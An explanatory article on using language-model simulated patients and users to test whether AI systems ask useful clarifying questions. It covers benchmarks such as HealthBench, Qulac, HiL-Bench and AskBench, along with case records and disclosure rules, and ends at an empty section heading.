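# Simulated users and patients for testing how well AI systems gather information

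## Why a question cannot be judged without an answer

Simulated users and patients are language models that play a person who wants help. Researchers use them to test whether another AI system, such as a medical chatbot or a coding assistant, finds out what it needs to know before it answers. People rarely give all the relevant facts in their first message, so a system that answers at once has to guess the rest. It can instead ask a clarifying question to get information it needs before it answers or acts. This skill is hard to test because the system learns nothing from a question until somebody replies.

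Suppose a user writes that they have had chest pain since the morning, and the system asks whether the pain gets worse on the stairs and eases with rest. The question is sensible, since pain with that pattern points towards the heart. But if the test ends there, the system never gets an answer and never has to choose between sending the user to hospital and suggesting a painkiller. The tester therefore can't learn whether asking would have improved that choice. A score for the reply can record that the question looked good to whoever wrote the marking scheme, but not whether it helped.

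### What a single-reply score measures

HealthBench, which OpenAI released in May 2025, gives the tested system a fixed conversation, sometimes several turns long, and marks the one message the system adds at the end. HTN's *OpenAI introduces HealthBench benchmark for evaluating capabilities of health AI systems* (2025) quotes OpenAI's description of the task: "to provide the best possible response to the user's last message." The benchmark has 5,000 health conversations and 48,562 marking criteria that 262 physicians wrote, with a median of 11 criteria per conversation, according to *ClinConsensus* (2026), a Chinese medical benchmark that compares its own design with HealthBench's.

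A second language model, originally GPT-4.1, then grades that message against each criterion separately. Each criterion is worth between −10 and 10 points, with negative points for things a good reply avoids (*Safety-Preserving Medical LLM Fine-Tuning via Bilevel Data Selection*, 2026). The score for a conversation is the points earned divided by the positive points available. The benchmark averages these scores and clips the result to between 0 and 1.

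HealthBench does give credit for asking. Inspect Evals' *HealthBench*, an open-source version of the test, lists 594 of the 5,000 conversations under a "context seeking" theme, which covers recognising that information is missing and asking for it. Across all themes, 16% of the criteria come under "context awareness", which includes seeking clarification. For the chest pain message, a physician might write the criterion "asks whether the pain comes on with exertion" and give it 7 points. The grader would award all 7 points to a system that asked this, even if the system would then misread the answer.

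The newer HealthBench Professional keeps the format but uses clinicians' own queries instead of the general public's. OpenAI selected its 525 cases from 15,079 conversations with clinicians, and GPT-5.4 is the grader (Cruz and Rey-Blanco, *MDIA*, 2026). In each case the tested system writes only the next reply, and the reported score is adjusted for length (*InclusionMed*, 2026). OpenAI also still uses the original HealthBench. It included results in the system card for GPT-6 Astra, the document that reports the model's safety tests, and corrected the figures in September 2026.

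*Position* (2026), a paper arguing that medical AI neglects real treatment outcomes, compared the 1,135 criteria of HealthBench Professional, one of the newer rubrics, with clinical guidelines. It set aside 150 criteria as not clinical, including those for formatting and context seeking, and found guideline support for 881 of the remaining 985. Guidelines can specify which drug to give, but credit for asking questions apparently has to rest on the judgement of the physicians who wrote the criteria.

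That judgement has value because a physician who rewards the question about stairs is drawing on the answers of many earlier patients. A single-reply test also costs little to run, is easy to repeat, and can catch a system that never asks anything. If expert approval closely matched how useful a question is, there would be little reason to build a more elaborate test.

But questioning that looks good doesn't always lead to good results. *MedRoundsQA* (2026) let models question a patient for up to 20 turns and recorded the share of medical-history items they covered, which is roughly what an examiner would call thoroughness. Kimi-K2.5 had the best diagnostic accuracy, at 42%, but covered only 14% of the items. HuatuoGPT covered the most, at 37%, and got 36% of diagnoses right. Coverage is a cruder measure than a physician's opinion of a particular question, so this doesn't refute the physicians,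 but it suggests caution about scoring the questions alone.

Scores on complete information are also no substitute for testing a model in conversation. In *KlinikeBench* (2026), two DeepSeek models diagnosed about equally well when the prompt contained the whole intake record, at 63.9% and 64.2%. In conversation, their scores fell to 29.4% and 18.0%, while GPT-5.4 improved by 12.9 points. The conversation changed how the information was presented as well as who had to ask for it, so questioning can't explain the whole drop. Still, the two DeepSeek models' scores on the complete record could not have predicted the gap between them in conversation.

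### Why logs and reference questions do not fill the gap

Transcripts of real conversations contain answers, but only to the questions that somebody asked. If the clinician asked the chest pain patient about smoking but not about stairs, the transcript contains a reply only about smoking. When a tested system asks about stairs, the transcript has no answer, and everything the patient says later comes from a conversation the system did not have.

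HealthBench Professional has this feature to a small extent. Cruz and Rey-Blanco count 115 cases with a further user turn, such as a request for a table of permitted foods after a question about a diet. That turn follows the reply stored in the dataset, regardless of what the tested system would have said.

Collecting more search logs does not help much. *MIMICS* (Zamani, Quispe and colleagues, 2020) contains data on clarifying questions that Microsoft's search engine Bing showed to its users, each with up to five answers to click on. The main set covers 414,362 different queries, but it records the response to only one question and its set of options for each query, so it does not show how users would have responded to another question. In a second set of 64,007 queries, Bing showed different groups of users different versions of the question and its options for the same query, with an average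 of 2.64 versions per query. This allows a fair comparison between those versions, but not with a new question that another system might ask. Both sets also measure results by clicks, which do not show whether people found what they wanted.

*MIMICS* also includes human ratings of each question, made before the raters could see its answer options. These ratings disagree with the click data. Questions attached to one-word queries got the highest average quality rating, about 1.73 out of 2, but the least engagement in the main log. As queries got longer, engagement rose and rated quality tended to fall. Clicks have their own biases, so this doesn't show that the raters were wrong, but the two measures can't both be reliable proxies for usefulness.

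Testers also use fixed dialogues to score a system's question by how closely it matches the one in the transcript, which they treat as correct. The usual measures, BLEU and ROUGE, count shared words and phrases. If the reference question is "Does the pain spread to your arm?", then "Does the pain spread to your foot?" scores very well, while "Any discomfort in the jaw or shoulder?" scores badly, even though it is a much better question. Zamani and colleagues "strongly discourage" using either measure for clarifying questions because both correlate poorly with user satisfaction and with the quality of the clarification.

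A language model that compares meanings would avoid that mistake, but it would not solve a deeper problem, which is that there are usually several good questions to ask. *Conversational Information Seeking* (Zamani, Trippas and colleagues, 2023) warns that a capable system can appear to perform poorly on a fixed dataset when it is only doing the task differently. The reference question is also just the one someone happened to ask, and nobody has shown that it helped.

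### The value of a question

The value of a question is the expected outcome score after the answer, minus the expected outcome score without it, minus the cost of asking:

value = E[score after the answer] − E[score without the question] − cost of asking

The outcome score measures the end result, such as a correct diagnosis, the right level of urgency or a completed task. The E in the formula stands for "expected", meaning the score is averaged over everyone who might have sent this message, since the system doesn't know which of them it is talking to.

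As an example with invented numbers, suppose the chest pain comes from either a strained muscle (condition A, probability 0.7) or a heart problem (condition B, probability 0.3). If the system asks nothing, its best guess is A, which is right 70% of the time. Suppose it instead asks a yes/no question to which 90% of B patients and 10% of A patients answer yes, and it diagnoses B after a yes and A after a no. Out of 100 patients, 27 of the 30 with B say yes and 63 of the 70 with A say no, so the system is right about 90 of them, a gain of 20 percentage points. If the tester deducts 2 points for the user's time and patience, the value of the question is 18.

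The same 100 patients show why one transcript is not enough to judge a question. Asking the question leads to a correct diagnosis for 27 people whom the system would have misdiagnosed. It also leads to a wrong diagnosis for the 7 A patients who say yes, whom the system would otherwise have diagnosed correctly. It changes nothing for the other 66. A tester who read only one of those 7 conversations would see a good question followed by a mistake, so the definition uses an average and a test needs many cases.

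Suppose 60% of B patients and 40% of A patients would answer yes to a second question. The question is on topic and informative, since a yes raises the probability of B from 30% to about 39%. But A remains the better guess whichever answer comes back, so the gain is zero, and the value is negative after subtracting the penalty for asking. In general, if a share s of B patients and a smaller share f of A patients say yes, the gain is 0.3s − 0.7f when that is above zero, and zero otherwise. The two questions could look equally sensible on the page, because the difference between them lies in how patients answer, which can't be determined from the wording.

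Someone who already knew all these probabilities could calculate the value of a question without any conversation. A physician who writes a criterion perhaps estimates that value roughly from experience. For open-ended questions about real cases, nobody knows the probabilities, so the practical approach is to let the system ask, give it an answer and see what it decides. This also tests whether the system uses the answer properly, which the calculation assumes. A system that asks the first question and ignores the reply gains nothing, and a source that sometimes gives wrong answers would also reduce the 20 points.

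The tester must choose two parts of the formula, the outcome score and the cost. Plain accuracy treats both mistakes alike, but a missed heart attack is far worse than a needless trip to hospital. A score that reflected this might make "go to hospital" the best advice before any question is asked, and the question would then be valuable because it could spare people the trip. The cost has to be in the same units as the score to be subtracted from it. Some researchers avoid this conversion by dividing instead. Zamani and colleagues describe a model of conversational search that divides the gain, measured by the relevant documents a user assessed, by the cost, measured by the time the user spent. A ratio is convenient for comparing ways of asking, but it can give a high score to a question that gains almost nothing in almost no time.

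### The three parties in a test

A test that measures value this way needs three parts. The tested system is the AI model or agent whose questioning the test evaluates. The answer source replies to its questions, and may be a stored answer, a rule, a language model or a person. The grader assigns the score at the end.

When the answer source is a language model, it works from a case record, which contains the hidden facts of the case. For the chest pain patient, the record might state that the pain began at seven in the morning, comes on with climbing stairs and stops after a few minutes' rest. A disclosure rule sets which facts the model volunteers, which it gives only when asked and which it withholds. For example, the model might mention the pain straight away but mention the stairs only when the tested system asks about exertion. The tested system will eventually ask about an unrecorded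 fact, one that the case record doesn't contain, such as the age at which the patient's father died, and the model must still reply. Fidelity is how closely the model keeps to its case record and to the behaviour of the people it represents.

The term "simulated patient" has two meanings. In AI research it normally means a language model that plays a patient. *CLIMB* (2026), a benchmark for patients with several conditions at once, describes the standard interactive test as a doctor model paired with a simulated patient. Medical educators used the term first, for a person, often an actor, who plays a patient so that students can practise. They also use "standardized patient" for a person trained to portray the same case consistently to everyone who examines them. Here, "simulated patient" means the model and "standardized patient" means the trained person. A simulated user is a model that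 does the same job outside medicine, for example by playing a customer who wants to change a booking.

The grader may also be a language model, and the choice of model can affect the score. *MeditronFO* (2026) had other models grade the HealthBench answers of gpt-oss-120b, an open model whose scores OpenAI had already published. One grader gave a score 16.3 points higher than OpenAI's on the full benchmark and 27.4 points higher on the subset of hard conversations. The paper therefore compares systems only when the same model has graded them.

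One model can both simulate the user and grade the answer. *When and What to Ask* (2026) introduces AskBench, a test in which a judge model decides whether each message from the tested system is a clarifying question or a final answer. If it is a question, the judge replies as the user and reveals more of the hidden request. If it is a final answer, the judge marks it against that request and a rubric. This removes the need for a separate user model and, unlike a single-reply test, lets the tested system get an answer to its question before it is scored. But if the judge misunderstands the case, it may give the tested system a wrong fact and then mark the resulting answer as correct.

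## Where the answers can come from

A tester can get replies to a system's questions from stored answers, a program that matches each question to a reference question, a structured record, a language model that answers freely, a person playing a role, or a real user. Sources later in this list generally allow more natural conversations, but their replies are harder to repeat exactly.

### Stored answers

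The simplest source is a file of questions, each with a prewritten answer. Researchers developed it for conversational search, in which a search engine can ask the user a question before showing results. In *Asking Clarifying Questions in Open-Domain Information-Seeking Conversations*, Aliannejadi, Zamani and colleagues (2019) wanted to score systems without a live user. Because nobody can collect human answers to every question a system might ask, they had systems choose from a fixed bank of questions instead of writing their own.

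The Qulac dataset starts from 198 short search requests, such as "dinosaur", that could mean several things. Each request has about four "facets" (762 in all), which describe what different users might want. Paid online crowd workers searched the web for each request and wrote questions about it. Other workers then read a request, a facet and one question, and wrote the answer that a user with that need would give. If the facet didn't cover the question, they marked it "No answer". The workers produced 2,639 questions and 10,277 question-answer pairs.

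In a Qulac test, the system picks a question from the bank and a program looks up the answer for the current facet. The program adds both to the original request, runs the search again and measures whether the results improve. With the original request alone, the top result was relevant 18% of the time. Asking the best question in the bank for each case raised this to 38%, while asking the worst lowered it to 15%. Qulac can therefore measure how useful a question is, but only if the question is in the bank.

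*ConvAI3* (Aliannejadi, Kiseleva and colleagues, 2020) extended Qulac into ClariQ, a competition dataset with 3,304 questions and 11,489 question-answer pairs. ClariQ also tests whether a system can tell which requests need clarifying.

Looking up a stored answer takes almost no effort, and the same question always gets the same reply. Most of the work is in writing the answers, since each new question needs an answer for every facet of the request. Until somebody writes them, the question can't be scored. For example, one ClariQ user asks about Fickle Creek Farm and wants to buy its products. The bank contains a question about the farm's location, but if the tested system asks "Are you planning a visit, or do you want to buy something?", there is no stored answer, even though the question is a good one. Giving it zero would penalise the system for asking something new, and using the answer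 to a similar question would measure the value of that other question.

Longer conversations are also a problem, because each worker saw only one question and couldn't refer to earlier answers. For *Building and Evaluating Open-Domain Dialogue Corpora with Clarifying Questions*, Aliannejadi, Kiseleva and colleagues (2021) combined stored questions and answers into about 1.6 million longer conversations for training. The user in these conversations can repeat the same information several times without acknowledging the repetition.

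### Matching against a reference question

A tester can keep the stored answers but let the system phrase its own questions, then match each question to the list. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026) does this for coding agents, which are AI systems that carry out programming tasks. Human annotators created three to five gaps in each of 300 tasks by removing information, making it vague or contradicting it. For each gap they stored a description, the exact answer and several example questions. A language model compares each question the agent asks with these entries. If the question targets a gap, the agent receives the stored answer. Otherwise it receives "irrelevant question".

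Each reply takes one call to a fixed model version, so the test is cheap to run and easy to repeat. Preparing the tasks costs much more, because each task goes through five or six rounds of human review.

The matcher had 97% precision against human labels, so 97% of the questions it accepted were on target. Its recall was 91%, so it wrongly rejected about one good question in eleven. Trinh and colleagues consider wrong rejections the more damaging error, and these figures imply that they are also more common. Wrong rejections matter because the reference models passed at most 5% of the tasks without the missing information. If an agent asked one good question about each of four gaps, and the matcher's errors were independent, the matcher would accept all four only about 69% of the time. The agent could reword a rejected question, but the rejection would still count against it.

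The matcher also rejects very broad questions, and it gives only one answer to a question that covers two gaps, where a helpful colleague would probably give both. The list of gaps may also be incomplete. *Interactive Prompting Assistant* (Le, Le-Anh and colleagues, 2026) showed a question-asking assistant task descriptions from HiL-Bench a little at a time. Of the questions that matched no listed gap, a judge model rated 36.1% to 42.9% as valid given the text shown so far. Some of these asked about details that came later in the description, so the share pointing to real unlisted gaps is probably lower. A test that treats every unmatched question as irrelevant will still penalise some sensible ones.

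### Looking up a structured record

A structured record is like a completed medical form. The tested system chooses a field, and a program returns its value. *DDXPlus* is a dataset of synthetic patients in this format, and the copy that *CLIMB* uses has 1,292,579 records covering 49 conditions. Each record draws on the same 223 fields, 110 for symptoms and 113 for "antecedents", such as past illnesses and risk factors. Some fields hold yes or no, and others hold one or more choices from a list.

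The system starts with the patient's main complaint and has to discover the rest. For someone with chest pain, it might select a field for pain on exertion and receive "yes". Looking up an answer is fast and always gives the same result. Every patient has the same fields, so new cases don't need new questions, but the system can't ask about anything outside those fields.

A "no" answer can be as useful as a "yes". *Towards Trustworthy Automatic Diagnosis Systems by Emulating Doctors' Reasoning* (2022) leaves out the share of questions that uncover a positive finding, because a doctor must sometimes ask about a severe disease to rule it out.

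The main weakness is that the system picks its questions from a preset list, so the test can't show whether it would have come up with them itself or phrased them in a way a patient would understand. The simulated patients are also simpler than real ones. According to *DDXPlus* (2022), the disease models behind them come from published papers and medical experts' experience. Because their answers are looked up, they also lack the errors real patients make when they forget a symptom or misunderstand a question.

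### A language model that answers freely

Sekulić, Aliannejadi and Crestani (2022), in *Evaluating Mixed-initiative Conversational Search Systems via User Simulation*, built a simulator called USi to answer questions outside the question bank. They trained GPT-2, an early language model, on the Qulac and ClariQ answers. USi receives a description of the user's need, the original request and the system's question, and writes a reply. A system could therefore ask the Fickle Creek Farm customer about visiting or buying, even though nobody had written an answer to that question.

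USi's answers to questions it had not seen in training improved search results about as much as human answers did. In side-by-side comparisons, crowd workers found the human answers more natural but showed no significant preference on usefulness. USi had more trouble with longer conversations. When the system repeated itself or went off topic, USi's answers sometimes strayed from the user's need and included made-up information.

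The search results are weaker evidence than they seem, though. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *An In-depth Investigation of User Response Simulation for Conversational Search*, tried a "simulator" that copied the user's hidden need, whatever the question was. On Qulac, the top search result was then relevant 28% of the time, compared with 26% for human answers. A simulator can apparently score higher than people on this measure by revealing too much, and such a simulator would make even a useless question look valuable.

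GPT-4 had a milder form of this problem. When a user wanted the sports section of a newspaper, the system asked, "Which medium do you prefer the newspaper to be in?" The human replied "I don't understand", while GPT-4 answered that either a physical or a digital format would do. Wang and colleagues worry that such cooperative answers would hide the difference between clear and confusing questions.

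Simulators also get facts wrong. Wang and colleagues examined 360 answers from a different model, all of which shared few words with the human answers. About 34% were the wrong type of answer, such as "no" instead of "yes", and in another 10% the question needed a fact that the description didn't contain. At least 45% were reasonable despite their low word-matching scores.

Medical researchers use the same approach with a patient's case record. *MoBayes* (2026) tests a diagnostic system with three published patient simulators, each given the patient's true profile. One of them, PatientSim, can also vary the patient's personality, language ability, memory and mental state.

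A free-answering model can respond to almost any question with a single model call. But its replies may change from run to run, and how closely they follow the record depends heavily on the model's instructions. If the model is commercial and its provider changes or withdraws it, testers may also be unable to repeat the test.

### One model with three jobs

In AskBench, the test from *When and What to Ask*, one judge model plays the user, sorts the tested system's messages into questions and final answers, and grades the result. The 800 cases come from existing test questions with known answers. For half of them, a language model removes or blurs important details and lists what is missing. For example, a question about a 65-year-old man with diabetes, hypertension and sudden chest pain becomes one about "a patient" with chest pain. The other half keep the details but add a confident false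 claim that the tested system has to correct.

The judge uses the full question and the correct answer to sort and mark the messages. When it replies as the user, it is instructed to reveal only what the system asked for. It also checks whether the system dealt with every item on the list.

The conversation normally lasts at most three turns, and the last turn must be a final answer. The design makes it easy to turn almost any set of questions and answers into an interactive test, but each of the judge's jobs can affect the score.

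Deciding what counts as a final answer can be hard, because one message can both offer a tentative answer and ask a question. In the normal test, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 84% on the cases with false claims. A stricter version allowed two turns and required the first message to contain only questions. Under these rules, Gemini answered too early in 387 of 400 cases, and its accuracy fell to 1%. Gemini was no worse at spotting false claims, so most of the drop came from the rules about when it could answer.

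The judge may also reveal too much. Its instructions for playing the user include the list of missing details, so a vague question such as "Is there anything else I should know?" might prompt it to supply all of them. It could then credit the system with finding them. There is some evidence that the checklist scores for earlier turns are less reliable than the scores for final answers. When three judge models scored the same 50 conversations, each pair agreed 96% to 98% of the time on whether the final answer was correct, but only 60% to 80% of the time on the checklist scores.

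Marking the same transcript again can't reveal every error. If the simulated user gives a wrong fact that leads the tested system to a wrong answer, a second judge will probably agree that the answer is wrong, and the system will be marked down for the simulator's mistake.

The same judge also supplied the training signal for the paper's own models, so they may have learned its particular preferences. Reassuringly, the main ranking held when a different model, gpt-oss-120b, acted as judge. Using a separate component for each job still makes errors easier to trace, because the tester can check or replace one at a time, although separate models can share a mistake. Le and colleagues use one model to write the task description, another to ask questions and a third to grade the result, while a separate component supplies the stored answers. They also compared 340 of the grader's judgements with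 human ones and found that the grader and the humans agreed on correctness 94.4% of the time.

### People playing a role

A human role-player reads a description of a person's case, imagines being that person and answers the system live. For ClariQ, crowd workers read a description of what a user wanted and replied to questions from working systems. They could see the earlier questions and answers. Aliannejadi and colleagues checked a tenth of each worker's answers by hand and tracked keystrokes to catch careless work.

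People can respond to questions that no test designer expected, and can say when a question makes no sense. But they also invent facts. In the Qulac answers that Wang and colleagues examined, a worker playing someone who wanted cheat codes for PlayStation 2 games was asked what kind of games they liked. The worker wrote "Role playing", which wasn't in the description. Another worker, playing someone interested in computer memory, was asked who first studied the brain and memory. The worker treated this as a quiz question and gave a psychologist's name.

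Conversations with people are also hard to repeat because, as Le and colleagues point out, a person can't forget one version of a conversation before trying another. To compare systems fairly, researchers therefore need to use different people for each system or carefully vary the order in which each person tries them. Medical schools reduce the variation between people by using standardized patients, who cost more than untrained people because they have to be trained.

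Untrained role-players can be fairly cheap. Wang and colleagues paid crowd workers $12 an hour to rate answers. At that rate, testing ten systems on 100 cases each would cost about $2,000 in wages if each conversation took ten minutes. Recruitment, checking and platform fees would add to this.

### Real users

A real user brings their own problem, so no case record limits what they can say. The tester has them use the system, records the conversation and later finds out what happened. Real users are the only source whose answers include the worry, impatience and embarrassment of someone who actually has a symptom such as chest pain.

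A test with real people is the hardest kind to control. Each person arrives with a different problem, so the tester has to assign many people to the systems at random and compare the groups. The tester may never learn the correct answer, for instance if a patient goes home and doesn't see a doctor. Bad advice can also hurt someone, so a medical test needs supervision and follow-up, which can cost far more than the conversations.

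### Choosing a source

The cheapest adequate source depends on what the tester wants to do with the result.

| Purpose | Cheapest adequate source | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Debugging | Stored answers or a structured record | The replies are fixed, so a change in the result points to a change in the tested system. |
| Comparing models | A language model with a case record and a separate grader | Each system can ask its own questions about the same cases. If the tester can list every relevant gap in advance, matching against reference questions is enough. |
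| Estimating performance with real people | Role-players drawn from the people who would use the system | They misunderstand, forget and leave things out in ways a simulator may not, while the tester still knows the correct answer. |
| Approving deployment | Real users in a supervised trial, after the system has passed cheaper tests | Only real users show how people act on the advice when the problem and the consequences are their own. |

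## Building a simulated patient or user

The tester has to decide the facts of the case, and the rules for revealing them, before the test begins. A language model told only to play a patient with chest pain would answer every question fluently, but it would make up most of the case as it went along, so two tested systems would face different patients.

### The case record and what the patient knows

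Case records can come from exam questions or hospital files, or physicians can invent them. For *MedRoundsQA*, GPT-4o copied the facts of 1,387 exam questions and journal cases into a form with 24 slots, such as the time of onset, past diagnoses and tobacco use. Three resident physicians then corrected the forms against the originals. One record describes a 55-year-old man who has become increasingly breathless over the past few years. He has a dry cough and swollen legs, smokes a pack and a half of cigarettes a day and drinks about four bottles of beer. The slots for allergies, family history and past diagnoses contain "NA", and a separate field holds his diagnosis, emphysema.

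The "NA" could mean that the man has no allergies, or that whoever wrote the exam question didn't mention them. The form doesn't show which, and this becomes a problem when a tested system asks about allergies.

In *PATIENTSIM*, Kyung, Chung and colleagues (2025) instead used real emergency department records to build 170 patient profiles of 24 items each, including symptoms, pain level and medical history. Their simulator has no test results, so they limited it to five diseases that a doctor can tell apart by talking to the patient. They note that conversation alone can't reliably distinguish a heart attack from angina, in which the heart muscle is temporarily short of blood. A test that scored a chatbot on that distinction would penalise it for missing something it could not find out by asking questions.

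The simulated patient should know only part of the record. *PersonaChatBench* (2026), a test of chat assistants with varied simulated users, splits each medical case into an opening message, a private list of patient facts and material used only for scoring. The diagnosis goes in the scoring material unless the source states that the patient already knows it.

*MedRoundsQA* also removes the diagnosis, but it leaves the examination findings in the patient's copy. The model playing the man with emphysema therefore has his chest X-ray result, including the flattened diaphragm. Only its instructions, which forbid it to draw medical conclusions or volunteer information, keep it from describing the X-ray as a radiologist would. The harm is limited because the tested system also receives the examination findings at the start.

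In *From Dialogue to Diagnostic Hypotheses*, Mohammadi, Akrami Shamsabadi and colleagues (2026) gave a language model the diagnosis and its official criteria, and used it to turn psychiatric case notes into fuller characters. The simulated patient didn't receive the diagnosis, but they acknowledge that details written using the diagnosis can still hint at it.

Two psychology experts interviewed two versions of a simulated patient for each of 30 cases, one with a fuller character and one where the model had only the raw notes. Their first diagnosis matched the intended one in 29 interviews with the fuller characters and 24 with the raw-notes versions. Mohammadi and colleagues take this as a sign that the fuller characters behave more like people with the intended disorder. But the same result would appear if the characters were closer to textbook descriptions of the disorder than real patients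 are.

For the chest pain patient from the earlier examples, a short invented record might look like this:

| Part of the record | Content | Who has it |
|---|---|---|
| Opening message | "I've had chest pain since this morning." | The simulated patient and the tested system |
| Symptoms | Tightness in the middle of the chest since seven o'clock. It comes on when he climbs stairs and stops after a few minutes' rest. He sweats when he has the pain. | The simulated patient |
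| History | Aged 58. Smokes ten cigarettes a day but has told his wife that he stopped. | The simulated patient |
| Correct outcome | Possible heart problem. He should go to hospital now. | The grader |

### The opening message

The opening message determines how much is left to ask about. *Doctorina MedBench* (Kozlova, Salavei and colleagues, 2026) splits each case into an introduction that the tested system sees and further answers that the simulated patient gives only in response to targeted questions. On 254 invented cases, GPT-5 with a basic prompt averaged 0.66 exchanges with the patient, so it often answered without asking anything, yet it got 86.6% of the diagnoses right. The benchmark developers' own system averaged 11.85 exchanges and got 91.3% right.

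The two systems differ in more than their questions, so the gap of about five points doesn't show how much the questions helped. But the introductions, some with lab reports or images attached, must usually have contained enough to name the disease, which left little room for questions to improve the diagnosis. There was more room on treatment, where the scores were 37.6% and 54.5%. A tester can check for this problem with little work by scoring systems on the opening message alone before building the rest of the test.

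*DIPSY* (Shin, Kang and colleagues, 2026), a test of psychiatric interviewing, opens each conversation with a single symptom chosen at random from the patient's profile. Experts first excluded 25 of the 84 possible symptoms because patients rarely give them as the reason for a visit. Someone in a manic episode, for example, is unlikely to complain of inflated self-esteem.

### The disclosure rule

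Simulated patients tend to say too much. *State-Aware Virtual Patient Simulation for Training Psychiatrists in Challenging Clinical Scenarios* (2026) names oversharing as one of their two most common problems, along with too little variety in behaviour. They may overshare because developers train chat models to give complete and helpful answers.

Suppose the tested system asks the chest pain patient, "Can you tell me more about the pain?" The reply depends on the disclosure rule:

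| Disclosure rule | Reply |
|---|---|
| Share anything relevant in the record | "It's a tightness in the middle of my chest. It comes on when I climb the stairs and goes away when I rest, and I get sweaty with it. I smoke as well, if that matters." |
| Share one or two facts on the topic of the question | "It's a sort of tightness, in the middle. It started about seven." |
| Share only a fact that the question specifically asks for | "It just hurts. What do you want to know?" |

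Under the most generous rule, one vague question draws out nearly the whole record, so the test can't show whether the system would have asked about stairs. The strictest rule tests this, but it makes open questions useless, and doctors often start with them for good reason. The middle rule seems the best default, but which facts come out depends on the model playing the patient, so the stairs might come up with one tested system and not with another.

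Labelling each fact in advance reduces this variation. Mohammadi and colleagues give every fact one of four disclosure levels. The patient may volunteer it, mention it when the topic comes up, reveal it only when asked directly, or withhold it at first because it is sensitive. In the chest pain case, the patient might mention the sweating when pain comes up, reveal the stairs only when asked directly, and withhold the smoking at first. The experts flagged excessive disclosure in 3 of 30 interviews with these patients, compared with 11 of 30 when the model played a patient from raw notes. The two versions also differed in other ways, so the labels may not explain the whole improvement.

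These labels still rely on the model to follow instructions while it has access to the whole profile. Shin and colleagues remove most of that reliance by splitting each reply into two steps. The simulator first picks the one item in the profile that the question targets. A separate call then writes the reply using only that item, the conversation so far and some basic details about the patient, so it can't reveal that the patient smokes, for example, if it wasn't given that fact.

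This also links each new fact to the question that produced it, which makes the questions easier to score. However, it requires a second model call for every reply and makes the simulation somewhat less realistic. As in HiL-Bench, a question that covers two items gets only one answer, so Shin and colleagues tell the tested systems to ask about one thing at a time.

The simulator also needs a rule for when the patient reveals a withheld fact, or no system can ever obtain it. *State-Aware Virtual Patient Simulation* describes an earlier simulator that revealed medical facts gradually in response to repeated and targeted questions. It criticizes that simulator because the patient's willingness to talk didn't depend on how the doctor behaved or how much trust had developed. A rule based only on repetition would reward a chatbot that asked the chest pain patient about smoking three times in a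 row. The patient could instead reveal the fact after the system explains why it needs to know, which is closer to what a tactful doctor does, but a person or model would then have to judge whether the explanation was good enough.

### Facts the record does not contain

When the system being tested asks about a fact the case doesn't include, the simulator can answer "no", answer "I don't know", or invent a finding that fits the case. These replies give the system very different evidence.

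In the earlier example, 30% of the patients had a heart problem. Suppose that 90% of them would say yes to the question about stairs, compared with 10% of those with a strained muscle. Now suppose the patient has a heart problem, but the record doesn't mention stairs. A system that takes the reply at face value would update as follows:

| Reply to the question about stairs | Probability of a heart problem afterwards |
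|---|---|
| "No" | About 5% |
| "I don't know" | 30%, if both groups are equally likely to say this |
| An invented "yes" | About 79% |

#### Answering "no"

When a system asks about a symptom that isn't in the patient's record, the simulated patient should answer "no" only if the record lists every symptom the patient has. If the record's author left the symptom out, "no" is false evidence, and a system that reasons well from it will do worse. The mistake can also be dangerous outside the test, because developers might tune a system on conversations in which unrecorded symptoms are always treated as absent. *PersonaChatBench* therefore treats missing facts as unknown. If the source doesn't mention allergies, the simulated patient isn't allowed to claim to have none.

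#### Answering "I don't know"

Answering "I don't know" avoids false evidence, but it sounds odd when a patient is asked something he would obviously know, such as whether he is sweating, rather than what his grandfather died of. Exam writers also usually include the facts that matter, so "I don't know" suggests that further questions on the topic won't be useful. A system that had practised on many such cases could learn to use this hint.

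Kyung and colleagues criticise both answering "I don't know" and assuming that any unrecorded test result is normal. They argue that either way, doctors can only usefully explore what the record contains, and that an assumed normal result can also mislead them. They instead leave out physical examinations and laboratory tests and simulate only the conversation about symptoms and history, where some uncertainty is natural. This reduces the problem, but a doctor can still ask about a symptom that the profile doesn't mention.

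#### Inventing a consistent finding

In Microsoft's sequential diagnosis benchmark, SDBench (2025), a language model called the gatekeeper is given a published case from the *New England Journal of Medicine* and releases information when the tested system requests it. If the system asks for something the case doesn't contain, the gatekeeper makes up a finding consistent with the rest of the case. The tested system can't tell which findings are made up, so it can pursue an unusual idea without learning from the reply that the original doctors didn't pursue it.

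A finding that the gatekeeper invents can be consistent with the diagnosis or only with the recorded symptoms, and both can cause problems. If the gatekeeper draws on the diagnosis, it may produce the textbook result for that disease, and even a poorly chosen test will then point towards the right answer. Testers therefore need to check whether gatekeepers leak the diagnosis. If the gatekeeper considers only the recorded symptoms, the invented finding may fit them and still be wrong for the disease. In both cases, the tester should save every invented finding, mark it as synthetic and reuse it, so that later systems that ask for it get the same answer.

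#### Combining the rules

*MedRoundsQA* uses three answering rules to check candidate simulators:

- If the record contains the answer, the reply must agree with it.
- If the record can't answer the question, the patient must say that they don't know.
- If the question is about a symptom that isn't in the record, the patient must say "No".

This is a sensible division, since people usually know their own symptoms better than their family history. But it treats every symptom that an exam writer left out as absent. The published instructions also conflict with it, because they tell the simulated patient to say "I am not sure about that" when a symptom is missing from the record, while the check counts only "No" as correct. Anyone adopting a mixed rule should check that the prompt and the scoring agree.

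Experts disagree about whether a simulated patient makes an error when it denies a symptom that its profile doesn't mention. Shin and colleagues instruct their simulator to express uncertainty or report that a symptom is absent when nothing in the profile matches the question. Three clinical psychologists rated how well the simulated patients kept to their profiles in 46 conversations. One treated these denials as violations and gave an average score of 3.93 out of 5. The other two accepted them and gave averages of 4.87 and 4.75. The psychologist who objected was also the most experienced, with at least seven years of practice after qualifying, compared with three or fewer for the others. The combined score of 4.72 doesn't show this disagreement because it uses the majority's rating in each case.

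Shin and colleagues still have the simulated patient deny any symptom missing from its profile, because each profile contains enough symptoms to meet the full criteria for its disorder. A denial can then rule out a competing diagnosis but never the correct one. That argument works for profiles that researchers build to be complete, but not for hospital files or exam questions, which may omit a decisive symptom. If the patient can answer either "no" or "I'm not sure" about a missing symptom, one system may get a "no" that rules out a disorder while another asks the same question and gets an "I'm not sure" that doesn't.

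The best remedy is probably to put more facts in the record. A tester can run a few pilot conversations, list the questions that the record doesn't cover and ask a clinician to add the missing facts, including explicit negatives such as "no fever". The simulated patient can then answer "I don't know" to any remaining questions, since that reply is the least likely of the three to mislead.

### Persona and agenda

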